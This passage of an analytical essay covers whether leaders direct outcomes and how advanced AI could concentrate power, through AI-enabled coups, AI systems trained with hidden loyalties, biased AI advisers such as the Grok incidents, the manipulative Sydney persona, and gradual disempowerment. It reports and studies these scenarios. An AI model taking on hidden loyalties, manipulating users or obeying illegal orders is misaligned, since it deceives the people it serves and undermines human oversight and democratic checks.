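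In a chain of 100 cafes with α = 0.2 and λ = 1.5 (invented figures), the condition holds once headquarters can process at least 81 of them. Headquarters' capacity may improve a little every year, but the better owner can change all at once because the model compares only two arrangements. The formula gives only a sufficient condition, so the switch could come earlier.

Some firms moved decisions to the centre long before modern AI. In the 1980s Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system to tell each shop when to mix dough, when to bake and when to hand out free samples. Walmart linked its stores to headquarters by satellite from 1987, and staff there decided what each store would stock. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also report that the four largest American retailers' share of the market rose from under 15 percent in the 1970s to over 40 percent today. But these firms still operated within a market.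 Walmart's planners could see what suppliers charged and whether shoppers bought the goods, and they could measure success by profit. A planner who ran the whole economy would need substitutes for all three.

Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, replies that headquarters also has tacit knowledge, such as how to run a supply chain or a marketing campaign. If AI gives a cafe owner those skills, she may no longer need the chain. He also doubts that a model of firms can support conclusions about Hayek and command economies. His optimism depends on many people having access to good AI, and he accepts that competition and regulation will affect whether they do.

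Some knowledge may stay out of reach. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026) reports an argument by Collins and Thorne that scientists decide which papers to take seriously partly through conversation in small expert groups, which language models can't currently join. *Hivemind* (2026), which proposes a system for sharing tacit knowledge between AI agents, acknowledges an older view that people share such knowledge only when they trust one another. A frightened official has as much reason to mislead a machine as to mislead a minister. Cameras and sensors can sometimes collect the information without him, for example by photographing crops from the air.

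### People who know that somebody is predicting them

Better records of past behaviour help less when people change what they do in response. Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that the relationships in economic models estimated under one policy may break down under another because people adjust their plans. A smuggler can choose among ten roads by rolling a ten-sided die each night. Police who can watch only one road will then catch him one night in ten on average, however much data and computing power they have.

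A forecast can be correct even when people react to it. Suppose an AI publishes a forecast that x percent of drivers will take a bridge, and drivers who want to avoid traffic respond so that 80 − 0.6x percent take it. A forecast of 50 percent comes true, since 80 − 30 = 50. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed in 1954 that, under fairly general conditions, some public forecast will be correct even though people react to it. But in this example only the 50 percent forecast comes true, so an honest forecaster can't choose the result. The AI could get 68 percent of drivers to take the bridge by announcing 20 percent, but only until they learned to ignore its forecasts.

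AI also complicates the society that a central planner would have to control. Firms and citizens can use it to invent products, look for loopholes and react to a new rule within seconds. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig recognise this as a possible "red queen" race, in which machines keep adding to the contingencies that other machines have to handle. In Ashby's example, if AI raised the controller's possible responses from 100 to 1,000 and the disturbances from 1,000 to 10,000, she would still face at least ten kinds of outcome. If only the controller had AI and the disturbances stayed at 1,000, she could in principle get the result she wanted every time. AI's effect on central control may therefore depend more on how widely people share it than on how powerful it is.

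Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect the exceptions to shrink as AI improves. That seems plausible for stocking shops, but much less so where people have a reason to evade the planner. Even if Hayek's argument continues to rule out a fully planned economy, a society could become dramatically more centralised without anyone planning all of it, as a reader pointed out in a comment published by the Cosmos Institute.

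Control over detailed results tends to grow gradually as the centre learns more and has more responses available. In Ashby's simplest case, the ceiling on that control rises in proportion to the number of responses. Control can jump when an organisation moves its decisions to headquarters all at once. Forbidding or destroying things takes much less knowledge than building them, so a ruler may be able to forbid and destroy long before he can build what he wants. And if fear distorts the reports he relies on, increasing his control over people could reduce his control over results.

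## What changes when unconstrained leaders are replaced

If a ruler decides what happens in a country, a different ruler should make different things happen, and the difference should be larger where fewer people can refuse to go along. This suggests that we can test whether someone directs an outcome by seeing whether it changes when another person takes the same job and everything else stays the same.

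Most changes of leader can't be used for this test because conditions in the country help cause them. Voters tend to remove governments during recessions, and coups are rarer when the economy is growing fast. If growth picks up under a new president, she may have caused the recovery, or the recession that brought down her predecessor may have ended on its own.

### Deaths in office

In *Do Leaders Matter?*, Jones and Olken (2005) avoided this problem by studying leaders who died in office of natural causes or in accidents. The timing of a heart attack or a plane crash should have nothing to do with the economy, so these deaths come close to an experiment that replaces leaders at random moments. Across 130 countries, 105 leaders died in office between 1945 and 2000. Jones and Olken excluded the 28 who were assassinated, since an assassin may act because the country is in trouble. They could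 measure growth before and after the death for 57 of the other 77.

For each death, Jones and Olken compared average growth in income per person over the five years before with the five years after, leaving out the year of the death. China's economy grew by 1.7 percent a year under Mao and by 5.9 percent a year after he died in 1976. In Mozambique, income fell by 7.7 percent a year under Samora Machel and rose by 2.4 percent a year after he died in a plane crash in 1986. But after many other deaths growth hardly changed, and growth in poor countries swings widely anyway. They therefore asked whether growth changed more around these deaths than it normally does.

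They did not ask whether growth rose or fell, because some leaders are better than their successors and others are worse. (The average change was almost exactly zero.) Their measure, J, is the average squared change in growth, with each change scaled by what ordinary fluctuations in that country would produce. If leaders make no difference, J should be about 1. If they do, and a leader's quality is unrelated to his successor's, then

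J = 1 + Tθ²/σ².

T is the number of years in each period, here five, and σ is the standard deviation of yearly growth, about 6 percentage points. θ is the extra growth per year from a leader one standard deviation better than average.

| Leaders | Deaths | J | θ, in percentage points | Chance of so high a J if leaders make no difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 57 | 1.31 | 1.5 | 6% |
| Autocracies | 29 | 1.62 | 2.1 | 2% |
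| Democracies | 22 | 1.00 | 0 | 46% |

An extra 1.5 percentage points of growth a year is a large effect. After a decade, an economy growing 2 percent a year is 22 percent larger, while one growing 3.5 percent a year is 41 percent larger.

Jones and Olken also moved the dates of death five or six years earlier and found no unusual changes in growth. They could not predict the deaths from earlier growth either. Both results support treating the timing of the deaths as random.

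Among autocrats, Jones and Olken found the strongest effect for the nine who ruled without political parties and detected none for the 15 who ruled with them. They found a similar contrast between autocrats without a legislature and those with one. They found no effect on average in the poorest countries, though most leaders there were autocrats. They suggest that a leader may have little influence where the state barely functions. In Mann's terms, these rulers may have had despotic power but little infrastructural power.

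### Whether constraints explain the difference

The contrast between autocracies and democracies rests on few deaths. Even if leaders mattered equally in both, samples this small would produce a gap at least as large as 1.62 against 1.00 about one time in eight. (This is a rough calculation that treats changes in growth as normally distributed.)

Democratic leaders may also resemble their successors more closely than autocrats do. When a prime minister dies, a colleague from the same party usually takes over and often continues the same policies. If the correlation between a leader's quality and the successor's is ρ, the last term of the formula becomes Tθ²(1 − ρ)/σ². If democratic leaders affected growth as much as autocrats do, with θ at 2.1, but ρ was 0.9, J would be only 1.06, too close to 1 to distinguish with 22 deaths. Jones and Olken point out that their test can miss the effect of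 leaders whose successors resemble them.

A king may direct a war even if his brother would have ordered the same one, so replacing him with his brother would not show whether he had control. Similarly, if replacing a prime minister changes nothing, she may have had no room to act, or her whole party may be directing policy.

Democracies and autocracies also differ in how they choose leaders and how easily they can remove bad ones. Jones and Olken could not separate the effects of these differences from the effects of limits on a leader's power, though their comparisons among autocrats suggest that the limits matter.

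### Monarchs and their family trees

European monarchs provide a test because most inherited their thrones rather than being chosen for their ability. *History's Masters* (Ottinger and Voigtländer, 2025) studies rulers between the 10th and 18th centuries and uses a rating of each ruler's ability, which Jones and Olken lacked.

The ratings came from Frederick Adams Woods, a lecturer in biology who in the early 20th century used reference works and histories to grade monarchs' intellect. He rated 123 of 339 rulers in 13 states as clearly capable, 128 as clearly incapable and 88 as neither. He also graded how each state fared during the reign. The two sets of grades agree closely, but Woods might have thought a king clever because his country prospered. Ottinger and Voigtländer therefore added changes in each state's territory and urban population as two measures independent of his opinion.

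A prosperous state might still have produced abler kings, for example by hiring better tutors. Ottinger and Voigtländer therefore needed a cause of ability unrelated to how the state was doing, and they used inbreeding. The coefficient of inbreeding is the probability, in percent, that a person's two copies of a gene are identical because both came from the same ancestor. It is 6.25 for a child of first cousins, 12.5 for a child of an uncle and niece, and 25 for a child of siblings.

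Carlos II of Spain, who became king in 1665, had an inbreeding coefficient of 25.36 because his parents were uncle and niece and their ancestors had also married relatives. He did not talk until he was four or walk until he was eight, and Woods rated him as incapable. Carlos III, who became king of Spain in 1759, had a coefficient of only 3.9, and Woods thought him efficient and well balanced. Royal families did not know that inbreeding was harmful. Woods believed that marriages among successful dynasties produced better rulers, so any bias in his ratings should have made the harm look smaller.

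Compared with other rulers of the same state, a monarch whose inbreeding was one standard deviation higher was about 0.29 standard deviations less able. His state's territory changed by about 4.7 percentage points less favourably during his reign. If inbreeding affected territory only through ability, the effect of one standard deviation of ability is

4.7/0.29 ≈ 16 percent

of the state's territory. The same method gives 14 percent for the urban population and 0.8 standard deviations for Woods's grade of the state's performance.

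This estimate assumes that inbreeding affected states only through their rulers' ability. But a king in trouble might have married a relative to secure an ally, leaving his heir both more inbred and in charge of a weaker state. Ottinger and Voigtländer therefore repeated the analysis using only inbreeding from marriages before the parents' generation. The effects were slightly larger, at about 21 percent for territory and 20 percent for urban population. Inbreeding also made rulers less emotionally stable, but allowing for this hardly changed the estimated effect of ability.

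To see whether parliaments made a difference, Ottinger and Voigtländer scored the limits on each state's monarch, year by year, from 1 (weakest limits) to 7 (strongest). When Charles I dissolved the English parliament in 1629 and began governing without it, England's score fell from 5 to 1. Ottinger and Voigtländer counted a monarch as constrained if the state's average score from ten to five years before the reign was above 4. They used earlier years so that the ruler's own actions could not affect the score.

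For unconstrained monarchs, a one-standard-deviation increase in ability raised territory by about 14 percent and urban population by about 16 percent. For constrained monarchs, the estimates were −4 percent and −7 percent, and neither differed reliably from zero. In England, ability and performance were correlated before 1600 but not afterwards.

Ottinger and Voigtländer acknowledge that the statistical basis for this comparison is weaker than for their main result. But they found the same pattern when they measured constraint by how often parliaments met. The monarch's ability no longer made a difference where parliament met more than once every two years, on average over a century.

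### Telling a good leader from a lucky one

Leaders can matter in general even if nobody can tell which ones did. Easterly and Pennings (2020), in *Leader Value Added*, tried to estimate how much each national leader since 1950 had contributed to growth. They removed global and regional trends, then treated the rest of a country's growth in each year as the sum of a leader effect, a lasting country effect and luck. In their simulations, based on real data, the standard deviations were 1.5 percentage points for the leader effect, 1 for the country effect and 5 for luck.

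In any one year, luck is therefore much larger than the leader effect. It partly averages out over time, but a typical leader stays only about six years, and average luck over six years still has a standard deviation of 5/√6, or about 2 points.

The best estimate of a leader's contribution is accordingly much smaller than the growth record suggests. Easterly and Pennings compare growth under the leader with growth under the country's other leaders, then multiply the difference by a fraction, ψ. This is the variance of leader effects divided by that variance plus the variance from everything else. For a leader who serves six years,

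ψ = 1.5²/(1.5² + 0.43 + 5²/6) ≈ 0.33.

The 0.43 is the remaining uncertainty about the country effect after the comparison, and 5²/6 is the variance of luck averaged over six years. If growth under this leader was 3 points a year better than expected for the country, the best guess is that she contributed 1 point. The 95 percent range runs from about −1.4 to 3.4, so she may have slowed growth. We could be confident that she helped only if growth had averaged more than 7 points above expectation over the six years.

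Very long tenures are also a problem because they leave few years under other leaders for comparison. Robert Mugabe, for example, was in power for about two thirds of the years for which Zimbabwe has growth data.

Easterly and Pennings found contributions to growth distinguishable from zero for only about 45 of some 650 leaders. Autocrats were no more common among the 45 than among the rest, even though leaders' underlying quality appeared to vary more in autocracies. Growth is also more erratic in autocracies, which makes any one leader's effect harder to detect. The growth data may be unreliable as well. Martinez (2018) checked reported growth against the brightness of lights at night and found that autocracies systematically overstate it. When Easterly and Pennings tried other sources of growth data, the set of leaders with detectable effects often changed.

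The general result that leaders affect growth still holds. Easterly and Pennings estimated that leaders' effects on growth have a standard deviation of 1.33 percentage points, close to Jones and Olken's 1.5. But this is limited confirmation, because they inferred their estimate from how much more similar growth is in two years under the same leader than in two years under different leaders. Years under the same leader also tend to be closer together in time, so a war or an oil boom that lasted several years could look like the effect of a leader. The deaths in office remain the better evidence that leaders matter, though they give little support for crediting a particular strongman with his country's growth.

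### Powerful chief executives

If powerful leaders can do unusually well or badly, their organisations' results should vary more. Renée Adams, Heitor Almeida and Daniel Ferreira tested this on large American companies in *Powerful CEOs and Their Impact on Corporate Performance* (2005). They counted as more powerful a chief executive who had founded the company, was the only executive on its board, or held several top titles at once. Companies with powerful chief executives had more variable share returns, and both very good and very bad results were more common among them.

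Shared decisions could narrow the range of outcomes because people's mistakes partly cancel out. If five directors make independent errors of the same typical size and settle on the average of their views, the group's typical error is 1/√5, or about 45 percent, of one director's. When a chief executive decides alone, nobody else's views offset his errors or water down his brilliant ideas.

The result from Adams and her colleagues fits Jones and Olken's, but on its own it is weaker evidence that power causes the variation, because they did not have random replacements to study. Founders may run riskier businesses, and a board may give one person more power because the company's prospects are uncertain.

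### Influence without getting one's way

An effect on growth shows that a leader had influence, but not that he intended the result. The leader with the most significant negative effect in Easterly and Pennings's estimates was General Raoul Cédras, who overthrew Haiti's first democratically elected president. Foreign governments responded with sanctions that crippled the economy, which Cédras presumably didn't want.

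Carlos II is a more extreme case. Much depended on who was king of Spain, but Carlos was too ill to govern and could not choose his ministers or keep them in office. Ottinger and Voigtländer's results therefore partly show what happens when no one is directing the state.

The results on territory come closer to showing that rulers directed outcomes, since most kings presumably wanted more land. Capable monarchs fought fewer foreign wars but won a larger share of their battles, which suggests they chose their wars well. Most of the gain in urban population came from acquiring existing cities, and capable monarchs did not make cities within their original borders grow faster.

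Jones and Olken looked at policies as well as growth. Inflation changed after autocrats died but not after democratic leaders did, and they found no convincing evidence of changes in government spending, trade policy or armed conflict. Inflation is ambiguous evidence of direction, because some governments choose it and others fail to prevent it. To test for direction, researchers would have to record what each leader wanted before taking office, then check whether the country moved that way.

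### A slope or a jump

Jones and Olken divided countries into autocracies and democracies, and Ottinger and Voigtländer divided monarchs into constrained and unconstrained. Comparing two groups can't show whether a leader's effect changes gradually or suddenly as constraints increase. The table gives two invented patterns for the effect of a ruler's ability on territory, in percent, at each level of constraint.

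| Constraint score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual | 15 | 12.5 | 10 | 7.5 | 5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Jump above 4 | 11.25 | 11.25 | 11.25 | 11.25 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

If each score had the same number of monarchs, both patterns would give an average effect of 11.25 percent for scores up to 4 and 2.5 percent for higher scores. A researcher could not tell from these averages alone which pattern was true.

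Ottinger and Voigtländer's yearly scores contain more detail than that. Researchers could use them to estimate the effect at each score, or check for hysteresis by comparing monarchs recently freed from a parliament's constraints with those who had never faced a parliament. But their analysis of constraints covers only 206 reigns with known inbreeding, or about 30 per score if evenly spread. The scores are also ranks, so if the step from 4 to 5 represents a much larger loss of power than the step from 2 to 3, a gradual change could look like a jump.

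Companies might provide better data, because a chief executive's share of the votes can be measured exactly. Researchers have already used chief executives' deaths and hospital stays to measure how much they matter. With enough cases, they could check whether a death changes a company's results much more when the chief executive held 51 percent of the votes than when he held 49. His influence should jump at half of the votes if directors settle disagreements by voting, but rise roughly in proportion to his weight in the discussion if they usually compromise.

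Leaders whom nobody can easily overrule make more difference than leaders who face effective parties or parliaments, but the existing evidence could equally reflect a gradual increase as power concentrates or a sudden jump. In Svolik's model, a ruler's allies can no longer credibly threaten him once his power passes a threshold. Jones and Olken's 29 autocrats are too few to show whether replacing a ruler starts to matter much more at that point.

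## How advanced AI could concentrate power

Parliaments, parties and armies can restrain a leader because their members may refuse to cooperate. Advanced AI could weaken that restraint by doing those members' work. *Extreme power concentration*, an article by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, points out that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and that Amazon needs 1.5 million. Whoever runs something that large has to convince the workers that it is good, or at least acceptable. A small group with enough capable AI systems could run something as large without having to convince a workforce.

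Earlier machines took over narrow kinds of work, such as milling or spinning, whereas AI could take over many kinds at once. Nobody knows how soon this could happen. In a 2023 survey cited by 80,000 Hours, AI researchers gave a 50% chance that AI could do all human tasks by 2047, but when asked about automating all occupations, they gave 2116 as the date for the same odds. The two questions sound almost the same, so I wouldn't put much weight on either date. Some of the effects could begin long before AI can do everything.

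### Soldiers and officials who cannot refuse

During the Moscow coup of August 1991, officers of the KGB's Alpha unit declined to storm the parliament building where Yeltsin had taken refuge. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar consider what could happen once a ruler no longer needs people who can refuse orders. Their argument applies only if AI systems can do most military and government work, an army or government has deployed enough of them to matter, and a small group controls them.

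A government might replace soldiers and officials with AI because AI is cheaper, or because a rival state is doing the same. If it trained the systems to obey the head of state but not to refuse illegal orders, the head of state could order them to close parliament and arrest the judges. Officers in a coup try to guess which side the other officers will join, a problem that doesn't arise with machines under a single command. Davidson and colleagues also warn that somebody could give AI systems hidden loyalties, so that they appeared to serve an institution while favouring one person.

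Suppose an illegal order has to pass through ten officers, any of whom can stop it, and each independently obeys with probability 0.8. The order succeeds about 11 percent of the time. Replacing five of the officers with machines that always obey raises that to 33 percent, and replacing nine raises it to 80 percent. The ruler's control rises smoothly, but each replacement adds more than the one before, from less than 3 percentage points for the first to 20 for the last.

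A sudden jump in power is also possible. In the simplified version of Svolik's model, a ruler's allies stopped resisting once he had 40 percent of the power. If he starts with 15 percent and gains control of every post that a machine takes over, he reaches 40 percent after automating about 29 percent of his allies' share. He may need less, because a few battalions have sometimes seized a country by persuading the rest of the army not to intervene.

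An attempt to seize power with AI could fail. Armies may refuse to deploy autonomous weapons without safeguards, although a war could pressure them to do so. Governments could buy systems from several suppliers, require more than one official to approve dangerous orders, and insist on systems that refuse illegal ones. The machines would also need fuel and repairs. The engineers who can change the machines' instructions could become a new ruling coalition, at least until AI can do their jobs. A ruler who seized one country would still face all the others. 80,000 Hours notes that no institution today makes all the important decisions, so even a coup in the most powerful state would leave many of those decisions to others.

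### When a government no longer needs its citizens' work

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, point out that for more than a century, about 60 percent of American output has gone to pay workers. Most people can buy things because they can do useful work. If AI did that work for less than a person can live on, most income would go to the owners of AI systems, data centres and other capital. Because capital is distributed much less equally than wages, incomes would become more unequal unless governments redistributed them.

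As a rough illustration, suppose the richest 1 percent receive 10 percent of all wages and 40 percent of all income from capital. When wages are 60 percent of total income, this group gets 22 percent of the total. If wages fall to 20 percent, it gets 34 percent, and if they disappear, it gets 40 percent. Its share rises steadily, by 0.3 points for every point of income that moves from labour to capital, with no threshold.

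Wages could rise during the early years of automation and collapse before it is complete. Kulveit and colleagues sketch this path, which was inspired by simulations by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh. Workers can gain at first because machines make the remaining human tasks more valuable. Rising pay would then be a poor guide to whether people were about to lose their economic influence.

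Politically, the argument is that advanced AI could make governments less dependent on their citizens. In 2024, income and payroll taxes on individuals supplied about 84 percent of the US government's revenue, and taxes on company profits only about 11 percent. A government funded mainly by taxes on wages has reason to keep people healthy and educated. If its revenue came mainly from AI profits, it would have less reason to do so, and more reason to please the companies that earned them. Strikes would also lose their force if employers no longer needed the workers.

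Kulveit and colleagues compare this with rentier states, which live largely on oil or other natural resources and can pay less attention to their citizens. The evidence on oil is mixed. The political scientist Michael Ross found in 2001 that oil exporters tended to be less democratic, but Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over much longer periods in a 2011 study and found no general tendency for oil to cause dictatorship. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one. But even the Norwegian government needs Norwegians as soldiers, officials and workers, so no oil state fully shows what would happen if AI replaced people in those roles.

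Governments could tax AI profits and share the money. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from an investment fund built with oil revenue since 1982. Kulveit and colleagues object that redistribution makes people more dependent on the state just when the state needs them less. In 2016, Alaska's governor cut the dividend roughly in half, and the state's supreme court upheld the cut. But residents could still vote, and in the next election for governor they chose a candidate who had promised to restore the full payment. So dependence on the state doesn't make people powerless as long as elections still work.

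Social outcomes would become directed only if one company or government gained a large enough share of income to make credible threats, as U.S. Steel could in Gary. Even extreme inequality would not by itself give anyone that control, because most owners of capital cannot act together.

### Advisers made by the people they might criticise

People who can't keep up with rapid change may ask an AI system what is happening and what to do. If a few companies make these systems, and outsiders can't easily detect a bias, the advice could favour the companies. A company might bias the advice deliberately, but 80,000 Hours adds that it could also happen because nobody had thought about how training might skew the answers.

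This has happened in a mild form at the AI company xAI. In July 2025, users noticed that its chatbot Grok sometimes searched for posts by Elon Musk, the company's founder, before answering questions about disputed subjects such as Israel and the Palestinians. According to xAI, the model searched for its maker's views when people asked for its own, and the company changed its instructions. That November, Grok's answers rated Musk as fitter than the basketball player LeBron James, which Musk blamed on manipulative prompts. Users quickly noticed and mocked both incidents, but a slight bias in thousands of answers about tax policy or mergers would be much harder to notice.

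80,000 Hours uses an invented story to illustrate how advanced AI could concentrate power. Two AI companies, Apex and Paradox, want to merge into one that would control 60 percent of the computing power behind American AI. The president proposes blocking the merger, but a government council whose AI systems run on Apex's technology predicts economic collapse if the merger is blocked. Citizens ask their own AI advisers, most of which come from Apex or Paradox, and get persuasive arguments that the merger serves the national interest. The president's proposal is quietly dropped.

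The story rests on the assumptions that the advisers change people's minds and that no independent adviser contradicts them. AI systems have persuaded people in experiments, but most of the effect faded within months. The effect of daily advice might last longer, but daily use might also give people more chances to learn when not to trust the advice. 80,000 Hours calls this mechanism the least studied of those it describes and doubts that it could concentrate power to an extreme degree without the others.

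### How one advantage could lead to another

According to 80,000 Hours, the greater danger is that these mechanisms could reinforce one another. Somebody who seized a government or a leading company could use it to amass wealth and control information. A very rich owner could buy political influence and prepare to seize more power. People who couldn't tell what was happening would find it harder to organise against either. The experts 80,000 Hours consulted disagreed about which mechanism matters most.

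Mann's theory left open whether a lead in one source of power should spread to the others. A simple calculation shows what the answer depends on. Suppose that each point of power an actor gains in one area brings k points in another, and that these bring k² points in the next. If this continues, the total gain from an initial point is

1 + k + k² + … = 1/(1 − k)

as long as k is below 1. With k = 0.5, one extra point eventually becomes 2, and with k = 0.9, it becomes 10. If k is 1 or more, the gains continue until something else stops them.

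The threshold, k = 1, is therefore in how easily one kind of power converts into another, rather than in how much power anyone holds. AI could raise k. A billionaire who wants an army today has to recruit soldiers and keep them loyal, but one day he might only have to buy machines. Courts, competitors and elections lower k. Nobody has measured k, and its value probably differs between areas, so we can't use the calculation to work out how close a society is to the threshold.

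### Losing influence without anyone gaining it

Kulveit and colleagues describe an outcome in which people lose influence but no person or group gains it. They argue that economies, governments and cultures have broadly served human interests partly because they depended on human workers, taxpayers and audiences. People also steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. If AI replaced people in most roles, both kinds of influence would weaken even if every AI system did what its owner asked.

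A company whose managers check every important decision its AI systems make loses business to competitors that check less, because checking takes time. Its managers can drop the checks or let the company shrink. Dahl's M is close to zero for each company, because customers would move to the others. If all the companies agreed to keep the checks, none would lose business to the rest, but they may be unable to make or enforce such an agreement. The loss of the checks would then be an emergent outcome, like governments' avoidance of policies that they fear would scare off investors.

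States could be in the same position. A state that insisted on humans making its military decisions might fall behind a rival that didn't. Politicians might keep their formal powers but rely on AI to draft laws, explain existing ones and judge whether a policy was working. Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder outcome, in which people live comfortably but have little say, and a more extreme one, in which they struggle to afford land, energy or food because AI-run businesses outbid them.

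Culture could also develop in ways that nobody chose. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes took on a moody, manipulative persona called Sydney. People wrote about it so widely that the descriptions entered the training data of later AI models. Kulveit and colleagues report that models from other companies, such as Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, fell into similar behaviour after a few lines of prompting. Nobody had planned for Sydney to spread, but AI companies now usually adjust their public models to prevent this kind of behaviour, which shows that people can still step in when they notice a problem.

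One objection is that AI systems have owners, and if the owners can direct them, power has passed to the owners and has not disappeared. Kulveit and colleagues would reply that ownership gives little control if an owner who changes course goes out of business, and that AI may work too fast and on too large a scale for anyone to supervise. This reply seems convincing for an owner with many competitors, but weaker for a monopolist or a dominant state, which could survive giving up some efficiency. Automation could therefore make outcomes more directed where one actor has no serious rivals and less directed where many actors compete.

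### Who controls the AI industry in late 2026

The most capable AI models come from a few companies, mainly OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI in the United States, and DeepSeek, Alibaba and several others in China. These companies depend on even fewer suppliers. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the advanced AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build. Konstantin Pilz and colleagues estimated in 2025, from a sample of AI supercomputers, that companies owned about 80 percent of the computing power, up from 40 percent in 2019. About 75 percent of it was in the United States and 15 percent in China.

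A December 2025 World Bank report gives similar figures for groups of countries. News Ghana's *World Bank Report Highlights AI Transformation and Growing Digital Divide* reports its finding that high-income countries, with 17 percent of the world's people, produced 87 percent of notable AI models and attracted 91 percent of venture capital funding. According to Financial Express' *AI leadership remains concentrated in THESE countries, says World Bank*, the bank warns in its *World Development Report 2026* that concentration leaves developing countries "potentially dependent on technologies they do not control". The bank attributes the concentration to a cycle in which strong AI industries attract talent and investment, which make them stronger still.

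The World Bank is nevertheless optimistic that poorer countries can benefit from AI. Daily Sabah's *AI gives lifeline to developing nations in weak growth era* quotes the bank's chief economist, Indermit Gill, as saying that they don't need large models or big data centres to do so. The bank advises these countries to adapt existing models instead of building their own, and to use several suppliers so that they can switch. Using several suppliers protects a country from any one of them, but less so if all the suppliers must obey the same government.

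Control within the American companies is concentrated too, though in different ways.

| Developer | Who has formal control |
|---|---|
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg, with about 61 percent of the votes |
| xAI | Elon Musk, who held 85 percent of the votes in its parent company, SpaceX, in May 2026 |
| Google | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, who together had just over half of the votes in its parent company, Alphabet, in 2025 |
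| OpenAI | A nonprofit foundation, which appoints the company's directors |
| Anthropic | A trust whose members have no financial stake in the company, and which can choose most of its directors |

People with formal control of a company can have less power than they appear to. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, as it was entitled to do. More than 700 of about 770 employees then threatened to leave, and Altman was back within five days. The employees had more leverage than the board. If AI could do most of their work, threatening to leave would give them much less leverage, whether they were defending a chief executive or trying to stop one.

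AI companies' revenue is still small compared with the world economy. OpenAI's sales reached an annual rate of more than $20 billion in 2025, and Anthropic reported a rate of $14 billion in February 2026. Both have grown quickly since, but even sales of $200 billion a year would equal less than 0.2 percent of world output. No AI company's income is close to that of a large state. Their influence depends more on how many other organisations come to rely on their models.

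Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that this concentration makes him uneasy. In February 2026, he said on the Indian entrepreneur Nikhil Kamath's podcast that power was becoming concentrated "almost by accident". Within days, Anthropic was in a dispute that partly tested whether AI companies can use that power to direct events.

### Anthropic and the Department of Defense

The US Department of Defense wanted access to Anthropic's model, Claude, for "all lawful uses". MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that Anthropic objected to Claude's use for mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government direct private companies' production. When the talks failed, he instead announced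 that he would label Anthropic a supply chain risk, and issued the formal decision on 3 March.

Anthropic challenged the department in two courts because the department had relied on two different laws. In the summer, a federal judge in California found that the department had illegally punished the company for its criticism. On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington, D.C. voted two to one to uphold the designation made under the other law. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) quotes the majority's view that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it performing authorised work. *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (ETV Bharat, 2026) reports that the judges accepted that Anthropic might have noble motives, but held that the law concerns "what Anthropic does, not why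 Anthropic does it".

The ruling lets the department remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in their defence work. It does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the federal government or require the company to supply a version of Claude without the two restrictions. So the government had a great deal of power over whether its own military used Claude, but it did not get Anthropic to give up the restrictions.

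Anthropic's power over what the military does with AI may be smaller still. Hours after Hegseth's announcement, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department, which it said also ruled out mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. If another supplier will do what Anthropic refuses, the refusal makes little difference. A refusal by all the leading suppliers would matter much more.

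On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the department's demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). A week later, 17 former national security officials supported the request. They argued that Hegseth had announced his decision before finding reasons for it, and that the ruling would discourage AI companies from adopting safeguards. They also mentioned that the department was still interested in Anthropic's Claude Mythos model for its cybersecurity skills.

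Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, reports that the government opposed a rehearing on 18 November, saying that the case raised no legal question of broad importance. The court had not decided by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected it to grant the request because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The September ruling stands until the court grants a rehearing. The government has also restricted the Chinese company DeepSeek. Howard and Lerman (2026), in *DeepSeek Order Raises Stakes For AI Supply Chain Diligence*, take this as a sign that supply chain powers are becoming more important.

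People who worry about concentrated power can reasonably disagree about this case. A private company's refusal could restrain a government as a general's refusal does now, and punishing the company would weaken one of the few checks that might survive automation. But a company that can decide what an elected government's army may do has a veto that voters didn't give it. A federal law on surveillance and autonomous weapons would leave fewer of these decisions to either Hegseth or Amodei.

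### What might keep power distributed

80,000 Hours takes seriously the possibility that power will stay distributed. AI may be less capable than its developers expect, for example at persuasion. If AI can't greatly speed up its own development, rivals should find it easier to keep up with the leader. Several companies would then sell similar systems to anybody who could pay, so a citizen, a newspaper or an opposition party could use AI as good as the government's.

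Competition protects well against a single ruler or firm, but it also drives the process that Kulveit and colleagues fear. Breaking up a dominant AI company could make a coup by its leaders less likely, while making it harder for any company to slow down and keep people involved.

Developers also release some models openly, so that anyone can download and modify them. In January 2025, DeepSeek released an open model, R1, that came close to OpenAI's best public reasoning model at the time. Once someone has a copy of an open model, its owners can't take it away. But running millions of copies takes data centres and chips, which are much harder to share than a file. Open release also gives dangerous capabilities to people who want to misuse them, so governments may restrict it as models improve.

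Regulation could require companies to give auditors and legislators access to their best systems, or it could redistribute the profits. But someone has to enforce the rules, and 80,000 Hours warns that closer government oversight might prevent a company's leaders from seizing power while making it easier for officials to do so. The dispute over Claude makes this concern more concrete, although the government was acting as a customer, not a regulator.

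Would-be rulers may also distrust AI. A general who suspects that an automated army might malfunction, or pursue aims of its own, has good reason to keep human soldiers. This distrust would fade as developers made AI more reliable, so research that makes AI obedient could remove one obstacle to a coup, unless the systems also refuse illegal orders.

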